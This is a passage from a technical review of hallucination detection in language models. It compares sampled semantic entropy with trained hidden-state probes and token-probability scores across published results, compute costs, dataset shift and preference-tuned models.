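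Setting the threshold also requires labels, because an EigenScore, like a semantic entropy, doesn't correspond to a particular error rate. The same EigenScore can mean something different for a model with larger hidden states.

A developer who collects a few hundred labelled answers to settle these choices could instead train a correctness probe on them. Srey and colleagues needed no more labels than that, and in *OpenHalDet* a correctness probe trained on each dataset averaged between 0.74 and 0.81 on question answering. The fixed formulas make most sense for a developer with no labels, but perplexity and answer length are simpler starting points in that case.

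## How close probes come to sampling, and at what cost

A probe avoids nearly all the computation that sampling needs. It is harder to establish whether a probe finds wrong answers as well as sampling does, because AUROCs from different papers can't be compared directly. Phillips and colleagues found that sampled semantic entropy had an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.731 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.851 for Llama 3.1 8B. That difference between models is larger than the gap between sampling and a probe for any one model.

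### Terms of a fair comparison

A comparison should test probes and sampling on the same answers from the same model, with the same labels. It should also use a tuned sampling baseline, since Lamb and colleagues raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by almost 0.1 for one model just by choosing a better temperature.

Semantic entropy may not be the best use of the samples either. Ou and colleagues tested 21 uncertainty methods on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models, using quiz questions, school arithmetic and programming tasks. The ranking depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning, but two other sampling methods, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Both measure how similar each pair of answers is, whereas semantic entropy sorts the answers into groups. A probe that matched semantic entropy could still do worse than the best sampling method.

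The comparison also needs baselines that use only the token probabilities from one answer, because there is little reason to build a probe that can't beat them.

### Scores from token probabilities

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, give a theoretical argument for the simplest of these baselines, the probability of the whole answer. They start from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a predicted distribution once the outcome is known. The expected penalty then measures uncertainty. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln p(outcome), and its average over everything the model might write is the entropy. Estimating that average takes many samples. The zero-one score instead gives a penalty of 0 if the outcome is the sequence the model considers most likely and 1 otherwise. Its average is

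uncertainty = 1 − p(y*),

where y* is the most likely sequence. Finding y* exactly would mean searching an enormous number of sequences, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer and compute

G-NLL = −Σ ln p(token | question and earlier tokens), summed over the answer's tokens.

G-NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer. It rises as the answer's probability p falls, so it ranks answers in the same order as 1 − p and has the same AUROC.

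The zero-one score has an advantage over entropy for finding wrong answers. Suppose a model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and its most likely answer has probability 0.6. That answer is wrong 40% of the time, whether the other 0.4 belongs to one alternative or is split evenly among forty. But the entropy is 0.67 nats with one alternative and 2.15 nats with forty.

Like any sentence probability, G-NLL depends on wording and length as well as meaning. Many researchers divide by the number of tokens to correct for length, but that causes a different error. If a model gives two cities equal probability, a one-token answer has a G-NLL of 0.69, and so does a ten-token sentence in which the other nine tokens are certain. Dividing by length leaves the one-token answer at 0.69 but lowers the sentence to 0.07, although the model is equally uncertain about the city in both cases.

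Aichberger and colleagues report that G-NLL matches or beats established sampling methods across a range of models and tasks. They also criticise earlier work, including the semantic entropy probe paper, for leaving out single-answer baselines altogether. This is not quite right about the probe paper, because Kossen and colleagues did test the likelihood of a single answer, though they divided it by length.

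Another score that takes little compute is token entropy, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. It uses the probability of every possible token, not only the chosen one. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats with one alternative and 2.65 nats with fifty equally likely ones, while the chosen token's likelihood is the same in both cases.

### Short answers

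Phillips and colleagues make the most direct comparison of sampling with both kinds of probe. They tested their seven models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. From MMLU they kept only questions that a model can answer without seeing the options. They computed semantic entropy from 32 samples at temperature 1 and applied the probes at the last prompt token. Each model generated a separate answer at temperature 0.1, and Qwen3 8B judged whether that answer was right. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

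| Score | Answers sampled per question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Semantic entropy probe | none | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Correctness probe | none | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Spread of answer embeddings | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Predicted distribution of meanings | none | 0.708 | 0.623 |

On TriviaQA, the entropy probe keeps about 85% of sampling's advantage over chance, and the correctness probe keeps 89%. Sampling scored higher than the entropy probe for all seven models, by 0.003 to 0.107. It scored higher than the correctness probe for five models and about 0.02 lower for the other two, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B.

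The gap is wider when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and the area averages it as the system flags more answers. The mean area on TriviaQA is 0.733 for semantic entropy, 0.673 for the correctness probe and 0.651 for the entropy probe. For Llama 3.1 8B the values are 0.734, 0.597 and 0.540, and random flagging would give about 0.30, the model's error rate. Sampling is therefore better at ranking wrong answers at the top, which matters when a system can check only a few answers.

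On MMLU, the correctness probe has the highest average, but this is weak evidence that it is better than sampling. It scored higher than sampling for four models and lower for three, and its average lead of 0.016 is less than one standard error. Its lead over the entropy probe is more reliable because it appears for every model.

All three scores are lower on MMLU, but semantic entropy's score falls by 0.141 and the correctness probe's by only 0.092. Phillips and colleagues attribute this to the kind of task. When a model lacks a fact, it has many plausible names or dates to choose from, so its samples differ. An exam question often requires reasoning, and a model that has learned the wrong rule may apply it in every sample. The entailment model can also fail to match different forms of the same correct explanation. The entropy probe inherits both problems from its labels, so its score falls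 too.

The correctness probe may also owe part of its score to recognising a question's subject. Suppose a model answers 70% of history questions and 30% of mathematics questions correctly, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that gives every mathematics question a higher risk score than every history question, but ranks questions within each subject no better than chance, has an AUROC of 0.70. That is higher than the correctness probe's average of 0.679 on MMLU. Scoring each subject separately would show how much of that average comes from recognising subjects.

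The last two rows show why the baseline needs tuning. Phillips and colleagues report that their predicted distribution does better than the measured spread of 32 sampled answers for four of seven models on TriviaQA. But they measured that spread after compressing each answer's embedding to 16 numbers, the setting at which the predictor did best. With 128 numbers, the measured spread scored 0.757 and the predictor scored 0.703.

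The main comparison probably underestimates how well sampling performs too, because the temperature wasn't tuned. It also has no baseline based on token probabilities, so it can't show whether either probe was worth training.

### Long answers

A paragraph can contain twenty claims, some true and some false, so one score for the whole answer is of little use. Scoring each claim by sampling takes a lot of compute. Suppose a model writes a 300-token biography with 20 claims, and a detector samples five 20-token answers to each of three questions per claim. The model then generates 6,000 tokens to check 300, not counting the questions or the entailment checks.

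*Simple Factuality Probes* (Han et al., 2025) trained probes on factuality labels and tested them on text from open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes did about as well as methods that draw many samples, while using up to 100 times fewer arithmetic operations. The 100-fold figure comes from the most favourable comparison, and the ratio depends on how many questions and samples the sampling method uses.

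*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger advantage for probes. Its probes score entities, such as names, dates and citations, instead of whole claims. An entity occupies particular tokens, so a probe can score it while the model is still writing.

To make the labels, the researchers asked each model for long, detailed answers to factual prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Everything except "supported" counted as hallucinated. The probe is a logistic regression applied to each token's hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Sometimes only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born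 in 2002", so part of the training objective encourages a high score on at least one token in each false entity. The probes in the table were trained on about 25,000 annotated answers from five models.

The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact is a set of prompts that call for long answers.

| Score | LongFact, 8B | LongFact, 70B | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
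| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.706 | 0.902 | 0.812 |
| Token entropy | 0.742 | 0.712 | 0.938 | 0.842 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.714 | 0.910 | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.918 | 0.948 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.965 | 0.983 |

The paper's abstract compares the probe with LoRA adapters, which scores 0.90, with semantic entropy, which scores 0.71. The adapters are small sets of extra weights trained inside the model's layers, so this detector changes the model it monitors. The linear probe, which does not change the model, achieves about 0.15 of the 0.19 improvement over semantic entropy.

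The adapters can make the model's answers worse. With the 8B model, answers from the version that scored 0.894 won only 34% of comparisons with the original model's answers, and MMLU accuracy fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. Obeso and colleagues largely solved this by penalising changes to the model's next-token probabilities during training. With a strong penalty, the detector scored 0.890, MMLU accuracy was 71.2%, and the model's answers won 53% of comparisons.

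Token entropy, which needs neither samples nor training, also did better than the linear probe on TriviaQA with the 8B model, and better than semantic entropy with both models.

### How much of the gap comes from supervision?

The probes in this experiment learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the other scores in the table used no labels. Semantic entropy was also at a disadvantage in long text because of how Obeso and colleagues adapted it. For each entity, they gave the model its own text up to that point, sampled ten continuations and had GPT-4.1 group them by meaning. A sentence that begins "The case was decided by" can continue with a judge, a court or the size of the majority. These continuations can all be true, yet their different meanings produce a high entropy. The earlier text can also hide real uncertainty, because a model that has already written a false date may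 keep to it in every continuation.

Farquhar and colleagues avoided both problems in their biography experiment by asking new questions about each claim. Obeso and colleagues didn't test that version, so their 0.71 applies to one adaptation of semantic entropy and may not reflect what sampling can do in long text. This could also be why Han and colleagues found that probes and sampling performed about equally well.

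TriviaQA gives some idea of how much each explanation contributes, because semantic entropy suits its short answers. If the linear probe leads mainly because semantic entropy is unsuited to long text, that lead should nearly disappear on TriviaQA. For the 8B model it does, falling from 0.135 to 0.008. For the 70B model it falls only from 0.153 to 0.138, so supervision seems to matter more.

The way the researchers selected the quiz questions may explain this. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only those that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Right answers in this set have almost no semantic entropy, so sampling mainly misses wrong answers that also have almost none. If every right answer had zero entropy, sampling's AUROC of 0.910 for the 8B model would mean that 18% of that model's wrong answers also had zero entropy, and its AUROC of 0.810 for the 70B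 model would mean 38%. A probe trained on correctness can detect some of these repeated errors, so its lead over sampling would be larger when they make up a larger share of wrong answers.

Obeso and colleagues also asked the models whether particular sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination. This gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long text. Fine-tuning the models on labelled examples of the same question improved the results only slightly. Using the labels to train a detector on the hidden states helped much more, although fine-tuning might have worked better with a different format.

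Some of the probe's lead may come from errors in the labels. In a test with known mistakes planted in accurate text, the annotation method wrongly flagged 15.8% of the true entities. If 30% of entities were false, 27% of the "hallucinated" labels would be wrong, and a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.87. Unlike semantic entropy, a trained probe can learn the annotator's habits, such as marking obscure details as unsupported because a web search rarely finds them, and so exceed that limit.

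Two more tests would separate the effect of using hidden states from the effect of training on hallucination labels. The first is to train the same token-level probe to predict semantic entropy, which doesn't require those labels. The second is to train a small classifier on the same labels as the probe, but with semantic entropy and token probabilities as inputs instead of hidden states.

### The cost of one query

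Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters receives a 100-token prompt, containing instructions and a 20-token question, and writes a 20-token answer. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, a multiplication and an addition, so each token takes about 16 billion operations. To compute semantic entropy, the system samples ten more answers and compares them using DeBERTa-Large, an entailment model with about 0.4 billion parameters that Kossen and colleagues used for short answers. Each comparison's input contains the question twice and both answers, for a total of 80 tokens.

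| Step | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and one answer | 120 | 1.9 trillion |
| Ten more answers, reusing the prompt | 200 | 3.2 trillion |
| Ten more answers, reprocessing the prompt | 1,200 | 19.2 trillion |
| Entailment checks (18 to 90) | 1,440 to 7,200 | 1.2 to 5.8 trillion |
| Linear probe | none | about 8,000 |

The computation needed for sampling depends heavily on whether the software reuses its work on the prompt. Phillips and colleagues count the prompt again for every sample, so ten samples take ten times as much computation as one answer. Modern serving software can store the results for the prompt and share them among the samples. The whole procedure, including the entailment checks, then takes 3.3 to 5.7 times the computation of a single answer. Sharing helps less when answers are long. With the same 100-token prompt and a 300-token answer, generating the samples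 raises the total from 400 tokens to 3,400, which is 8.5 times as many.

For answers this short, the entailment checks can take more operations than generating the samples. But they may not take more time, because an entailment model processes all 80 tokens at once and can handle many pairs together, while the main model generates its answer one token at a time.

Running the samples in parallel avoids most of the delay they would add, though not the computation. If the model takes 20 milliseconds per token, a 20-token answer takes 0.4 seconds, and ten samples of that length generated one after another add 4 seconds. The processor spends much of each step loading the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same weights for every answer in a batch. If the ten samples start with the main answer and have the same length, all eleven finish after about 0.4 seconds. If one sample runs to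 40 tokens, the score takes 0.8 seconds plus the time for the entailment checks. On a busy server, the ten samples also take up places in the batch that could have gone to other users.

Once trained, the probe adds one dot product. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that is about 4,096 multiplications and as many additions. Generating one token takes roughly two million times as many operations. Even the largest network that Phillips and colleagues used to predict a distribution, with 10 million parameters, needs about 1/800 of the computation required to generate one token.

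### Before, during or after the answer

In this example, a probe that reads the last prompt token can produce its score after 1.6 trillion operations, before the model starts its answer. If the system then declines the question, it saves only 20 tokens of generation, but it would save about 90% of the computation if the answer were 1,000 tokens long. Semantic entropy can't be computed this early because it compares finished answers.

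The disadvantage of an early score is that, like semantic entropy, it applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. A correctness probe applied to the finished answer can score right and wrong answers to the same question differently. This takes almost no extra compute, because the model normally computes the last answer token's hidden state anyway to predict the end of the text.

On TriviaQA and MMLU, both probes were limited to the prompt. They might have come closer to sampling with access to the answer. The entropy probe would probably have improved only a little, since Kossen and colleagues found only a slight benefit from using the answer token.

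Obeso and colleagues run their probe on every token as the model writes a long text. A 300-token answer needs 300 dot products, which is far less work than generating a single token. The system can also stop as soon as a score is too high, before the model writes more about an invented name. However, their best detectors find only about 70% of the hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. An answer with 50 supported entities would set off about five false alarms, so stopping at every alarm would interrupt many answers that contain no error.

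## Testing a probe on data it was not trained on

A probe is trained on one collection of questions and may work badly on another. Sampling avoids this risk because it needs no training set and measures disagreement anew for each question. Kossen and colleagues found that entropy probes did better than correctness probes on unseen datasets, but an entropy probe can outperform a correctness probe and still be a poor substitute for sampling.

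Sampling also detects errors better on some tasks than on others. Phillips and colleagues, for example, found that it did much better on TriviaQA than on MMLU. A probe tested on a new task can do worse for the same reasons, and worse still because the weights it learned in training don't suit the new data.

### How a shift changes the ranking

A linear probe ranks answers by w·h, a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state h. If every hidden state in a new dataset shifts by the same vector s, every sum changes by w·s, so the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same, although a threshold chosen on the old data may stop working. The ranking gets worse when the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones changes.

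Lee and colleagues found that this direction changes a lot between datasets. The cosine between the mean shifts of different datasets was about 0.12, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

A rough calculation shows how much that could lower a probe's AUROC. Within one dataset, the averages for right and wrong answers were 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along the mean shift. If the positions follow a normal distribution, a gap of 1.4 gives an AUROC of Φ(1.4/√2), or 0.84, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a dataset whose own mean shift has a cosine of 0.12 with the first, the gap shrinks to 0.17 standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.55. The calculation assumes that hidden states vary equally in all directions, which real ones don't, and a full probe uses more than the mean shift. But it shows how a probe can score well on familiar data and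 close to chance elsewhere.

### Four shifts to test separately

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. Changing one thing at a time shows which difference matters.

| Shift | Keep the same | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Question format and answer length | Leave one subject, such as medicine, out of training and test on it |
| Question format | The facts asked about | Rewrite short-answer questions as multiple-choice or yes-no questions |
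| Answer length | The questions | Ask for a few words in training and a paragraph in the test |
| Reasoning mode | The questions and the form of the final answer | Train with reasoning switched off and test with it on |

When the test changes the format, length or reasoning, each question exists in two versions. Both versions must go on the same side of the split between training and test questions, or the probe may do well because it was trained on the other version of the same question. The model may answer one version correctly and the other incorrectly, so each version needs its own correctness labels and samples for semantic entropy.

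### Nineteen kinds of input

Srey and colleagues made the broadest comparison of what transfers, training correctness probes on 19 kinds of input from five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used seven datasets in three formats: short answer (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes or no (BoolQ and StrategyQA), and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC).

Most of the inputs are hidden states, attention ratios or compact summaries. The hidden states are either taken from the last layer at the last token or averaged over all layers and answer tokens. The lookback ratio measures, for each attention head, how much attention goes to the prompt compared with the answer so far. Srey and colleagues call the compact summaries structured features. One keeps the ten highest next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer, and another does the same at every layer. Internal Variance has three numbers,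 two for how much the hidden states differ between layers and one for token entropy.

The table gives average AUROC for linear probes. The familiar-data column covers all five models, and the other two cover Qwen3 8B.

| Input to the probe | Familiar data | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden state | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
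| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| The same at every layer | 0.765 | 0.676 | 0.554 |
| Internal Variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

Probes that use hidden states or attention do best on data like their training data, and they still work well on a new dataset in the same format. Their performance drops far more when the format changes. Probes that use the lookback ratio fall almost to chance, perhaps because the amount of text to attend to changes when BoolQ prompts contain a whole passage and multiple-choice prompts contain the options.

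Srey and colleagues conclude that structured features are more robust under transfer. The table supports this for Internal Variance, but not for structured features as a whole. Token-probability features lose less performance than hidden states when the format changes, but still perform worse than the average hidden state. With Gemma 3 12B, the broad pattern was similar, but the ranking of individual features changed substantially.

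Internal Variance may transfer well because a linear probe on three numbers has only four learned values, too few to pick up much about a particular dataset. However, a probe on a single number can only learn whether high values mean right or wrong answers, and Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite directions. That explains why one of the two layer measures in Internal Variance, used alone, seemed to do better on new formats (0.661) than on familiar data (0.529 across the five models). Token entropy alone scored 0.421 on new formats, worse than chance.

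With Qwen3 8B, using small neural networks as larger probes improved results from some of the weak inputs on familiar data, but it did little for hidden states and attention and generally made transfer worse. Adding labels also had limited value, since the first 128 to 256 brought most of the improvement on familiar data. A developer with a budget for a thousand labels may therefore gain more by spreading them over several formats than by collecting them all in one.

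### From short answers to long text

Srey and colleagues then changed topic, format and length at the same time. They trained linear probes on about 7,000 short benchmark answers and applied them to long texts on 500 people, places, works and events, written by Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model split the texts into single factual claims, and another judged whether each claim was true. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on 256 labelled claims from one set of biographies.

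The table gives the average AUROC over eight other sets of texts, with the worst of the eight in brackets. Semantic entropy used five samples.

| Score | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.668 (0.618) | 0.626 (0.567) | 0.634 (0.591) |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.682 (0.571) | 0.606 (0.524) | 0.662 (0.592) |
| Last hidden state, trained on benchmarks | 0.577 (0.509) | 0.587 (0.520) | 0.551 (0.467) |
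| Last hidden state, trained on biographies | 0.620 (0.563) | 0.594 (0.528) | 0.562 (0.539) |
| Internal Variance, trained on benchmarks | 0.681 (0.593) | 0.591 (0.513) | 0.660 (0.604) |
| Token probabilities at every layer, trained on benchmarks | 0.687 (0.618) | 0.606 (0.538) | 0.609 (0.566) |

The ordinary hidden-state probe fails as a replacement for sampling here. It trails semantic entropy by 0.04 to 0.09 on average, and for each model it scores near or below chance on at least one dataset. Training on 256 claims from long text works better than training on 7,000 short answers, but still not as well as sampling.

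Srey and colleagues fairly describe their structured probes as broadly competitive with methods that need no training, including sampling. The most important comparison, though, is with token entropy, which is one of the three inputs to Internal Variance. The trained probe never beats token entropy on average, and the layer-by-layer probabilities beat it only for Qwen3 8B, by 0.005. In this test, most of the performance that remained after the shift was available from the output probabilities without any training.

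The biographies also show why a probe's drop on new data should be compared with the drop for sampling. For Qwen3 8B, the probe trained on 256 claims scored 0.782 on other claims from the same set and 0.647 on a separate set of biographies, with different people and almost the same prompt. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, fell by 0.100 between the same two sets, so most of the probe's 0.135 drop may not be a failure to transfer.

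Differences in the labels may explain part of the shared fall. The judge had reference evidence for the claims in the first set but not for those in the second, and it marked 33% of claims as correct in the first set and 67% in the second. For Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the probe's score fell by 0.105 and semantic entropy's by only 0.010, so most of the probe's loss was specific to the probe.

### Reading every layer

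If the most informative layer changes from task to task, a probe that reads all of them might transfer better. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues built such a probe in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025). It takes the hidden state of the last answer token at every layer, compresses each to 128 numbers and treats the layers as a sequence. A small transformer then learns which layers to attend to for each answer. The probe is trained on correctness labels, and the version for Llama 7B has about a million parameters.

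The transfer test used 20 pairs of training and test datasets, drawn from TriviaQA, Google search questions and three sets of Wikidata facts (cities, athletes' birth dates and film casts). The proposed method's AUROC was higher than that of semantic entropy probes by 45% for Llama 7B, 36% for Vicuna 7B, 25% for Gemma 2B, 18% for Alpaca 7B and 15% for Llama 3.1 8B.

These percentages are relative to the entropy probe's score, so they depend as much on how badly that probe did as on how well the new method did. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, a gain of 45% means that the entropy probe averaged at most 0.69. If the new method averaged less than 0.725, the entropy probe averaged below 0.5, which is worse than chance. This is quite possible, because with Llama 7B the new method scored only 0.574 going from TriviaQA to cities and 0.558 going from Google questions to cities.

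Reading every layer also doesn't account for most of the gain. An ordinary correctness probe on the last layer came within 1% to 6% of the new method, so it must also have beaten the entropy probe, by roughly 12% to 38%. Kossen and colleagues found the reverse on unseen datasets, so a developer can't assume that entropy is always the safer target when the data changes. One possible reason for the difference is that Suresh and colleagues labelled TriviaQA and Google answers by word overlap, and only a correctness probe can learn that rule's mistakes on one dataset and repeat them on another.

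The new method's results do little to justify its million parameters. For four models, it scored 1.3% to 3.6% higher than a correctness probe on the single layer that did best on the training dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model tested, it scored 1.6% lower. When Lee and colleagues ran it on their ready-made answers, with no shift between training and test data, it averaged 0.928, while logistic regression on the best layer averaged 0.952.

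The choice of language model made a larger difference. With Gemma 2B, the method scored 0.763 when trained and tested on TriviaQA, and 0.790 when trained on TriviaQA and tested on cities. With Llama 7B, the score fell from 0.820 to 0.574 for the same change of test data. Successful transfer with one language model is therefore weak evidence that the method will transfer with another.

### Probes that read the prompt before long reasoning

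Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe can predict success before that reasoning begins. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with low, medium and high reasoning settings, and read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The probe predicted whether the most common of five answers would be right. The scores are averages over three sets of mathematics problems.

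| Reasoning setting | Model's accuracy | Linear probe, AUROC | Small neural network, AUROC | Words of the question only, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe performs worse as the model improves. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained new probes for each setting, so the decline doesn't come from applying old weights to new data. A probe trained at the low setting and used at the high one would also have that mismatch.

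They suggest that long reasoning leaves the information in the hidden state but makes it harder for a linear probe to extract, because the neural network reaches 0.76 where the linear probe reaches 0.64. The evidence is thin because one of the three problem sets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, and the model got all but two of them right (93.3%) at the high setting. If the three sets count equally, how each probe happened to rank those two problems could account for much of the gap. In a separate test, the probes predicted the model's success rate on competition problems. At the high setting, the linear probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the actual success rate, compared with only 0.11 for the neural network's. The network may have overfitted, since it had 640 training questions.

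Another explanation is that the outcome isn't settled when the probe reads the hidden state. The model may still have thousands of tokens to write, each chosen partly at random, and one wrong step can change the answer. The hidden state can therefore contain at most the chance of success.

Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 98% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 75% chance. A probe that identified every hard problem would have an AUROC of 0.75. If longer reasoning raised the chance of success on hard problems to 86%, overall accuracy would rise from 86.5% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC would fall to 0.70. The probe would still identify every hard problem, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be due to chance. The score of the classifier that saw only the words of the question also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58, which fits this explanation.

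A probe may also learn how hard a problem is for people instead of how hard it is for the model. At every reasoning setting, hidden states predicted how hard students had found the competition problems, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.84. With more reasoning, the model solved more of the problems that people find hard, so human difficulty became a poorer guide to its errors. A probe that had learned to rely on human difficulty at the low setting would keep flagging problems that the model solves at higher settings.

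By the time the model has finished reasoning, its answer is more settled, so reading the hidden state then avoids the problem of an undecided outcome, but the model has to generate all that text first. The reasoning can also affect how well the probe works. Srey and colleagues had Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B answer multiple-choice questions directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after reasoning step by step. Probes that read the finished response generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning, and step-by-step reasoning only partly restored their performance. On harder mathematics problems, though, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes' performance. A developer who deploys a reasoning model should test the probe both before and after the reasoning, with the same reasoning settings the deployed model will use.

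### A protocol for held-out tests

1. Hold out whole datasets. Train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each. The held-out dataset must play no part in choosing the layer, the penalty on large weights or the direction of the score. At least one dataset should have the format and length of live questions.
2. Score the same answers in four ways, with the transferred probe, a probe trained on part of the held-out dataset, sampled semantic entropy and token entropy.
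3. Compute AUROC within each dataset before averaging. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a probe scored 0.894 when the researchers pooled three kinds of task and 0.859 when they averaged the tasks' separate scores. The tasks had different error rates, so pooling rewarded the probe for recognising the task.
4. Report the worst dataset beside the average, with the number of wrong answers in each and a standard error.
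5. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the reasoning setting changes.

The locally trained probe in step 2 shows whether a low score comes from poor transfer or a hard task. *OpenHalDet* trained and tested a correctness probe called SAPLMA on answers from the same dataset each time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.932 on tool use and 0.666 on summarisation. A probe trained on other data that scores 0.67 on summarisation might therefore have lost nothing in the transfer.

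A probe's lowest AUROC across datasets needs a standard error, because AUROC is noisy when a dataset has few wrong answers. Only 29 of Gemma 3 12B's 637 claims about books were wrong, and the AUROCs on that set had standard errors of about 0.05. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be lower than the true minimum. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.65 on each of eight datasets and every estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the lowest estimate will typically be near 0.61. Sampling's lowest score has the same bias, so the fairest comparison is the difference in AUROC between the probe and sampling on each dataset, with a standard error computed by resampling the same answers for both.

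Suppose the transferred probe scores 0.60 on the held-out dataset, sampling 0.70 and the local probe 0.78. Retraining the probe with labels from the new domain is then worthwhile, and a few hundred labels may be enough. With 200 or fewer, Lee and colleagues got better results from a probe restricted to three directions in the hidden state than from one that used the full hidden state, but with 500 or more the full probe was better. If the local probe reaches only 0.62, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to close the gap, and sampling is the better choice. If token entropy also scores 0.70 in that case, the service can use it instead of sampling or a probe.

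A service could use a distance score to find live questions whose hidden states lie far from the probe's training data, and fall back on repeated sampling only for those. If they make up 5% of questions and each gets ten samples, the service generates an average of half an extra answer per question. It would still need to check on held-out data that the probe does worse on questions with high distance scores.

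With an entropy probe, the service can also sample several answers to a random 1% of questions and check whether the probe still predicts how much they disagree. This adds about 10% to the number of generated answers and needs no correctness labels. This check won't detect a rise in errors that the model repeats in every sample, so the service still needs to check a smaller set of live answers against the facts.

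## Using probes on preference-tuned models whose samples agree

Training the model further can also make a detector less reliable, even on the same questions. Most models the public uses have had preference tuning, which is training on judgments of which answers are better. This often makes a model's sampled answers more alike, including the wrong ones, and semantic entropy can't detect an error that every sample repeats.

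### How tuning concentrates answers

A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this next-token training on example answers. Preference tuning usually comes last. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without a scoring model.

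When a model is unsure, predicting text and earning a reward favour different behaviour. Suppose the likelier city is right for 60% of questions like the one about the composer's birthplace. To predict text well, a model should give that city a probability of 0.6 and the other city 0.4. If each right answer earns one point, choosing cities with those probabilities earns an average of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points per question, while always choosing the likelier city earns 0.6. A model trained only to earn points would therefore give ten identical samples, with a semantic entropy of zero, and still be wrong 40% of the time.

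In practice, RLHF and DPO limit how far a model moves from its starting point. The ideal result of that compromise gives an answer y the probability

p_tuned(y) ∝ p_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where r is the reward and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. With β = 0.1, a typical value, a reward advantage of only 0.2 multiplies the odds of the likelier city by e², or 7.4. Its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.92, and the chance that ten samples all name the same city rises from 0.6% to 42%.

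Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effect in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models using the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. The branching factor was two to five times lower in tuned models than in their base versions, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. It also fell when they started a base model's answer with words typical of a tuned model, such as "Sure". Such words are a matter of style, so a drop in plausible tokens doesn't show how much the number of meanings dropped.

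### What unanimous samples do to AUROC

When all the samples for a question agree, its semantic entropy is zero. Right and wrong answers to such questions therefore get the same score, so the AUROC within this group is 0.5. Semantic entropy can still be useful across all questions if unanimous answers are right more often than the rest.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its samples agree on 40 of them, and it gets 10 of those wrong. Its samples disagree on the other 60, and it gets 40 of those wrong. Suppose also that, among those 60, entropy does not predict which answers are wrong. The model has 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a wrong and a right answer.

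| Wrong answer | Right answer | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples disagree | Samples agree | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Samples disagree | Samples disagree | 800 | 400 |
| Samples agree | Samples agree | 300 | 150 |
| Samples agree | Samples disagree | 200 | 0 |

The total is 1,750 points, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. The ten unanimous errors tie or lose every comparison, which loses 350 points. The AUROC therefore couldn't exceed 0.86 even if entropy ranked the other 60 answers perfectly.

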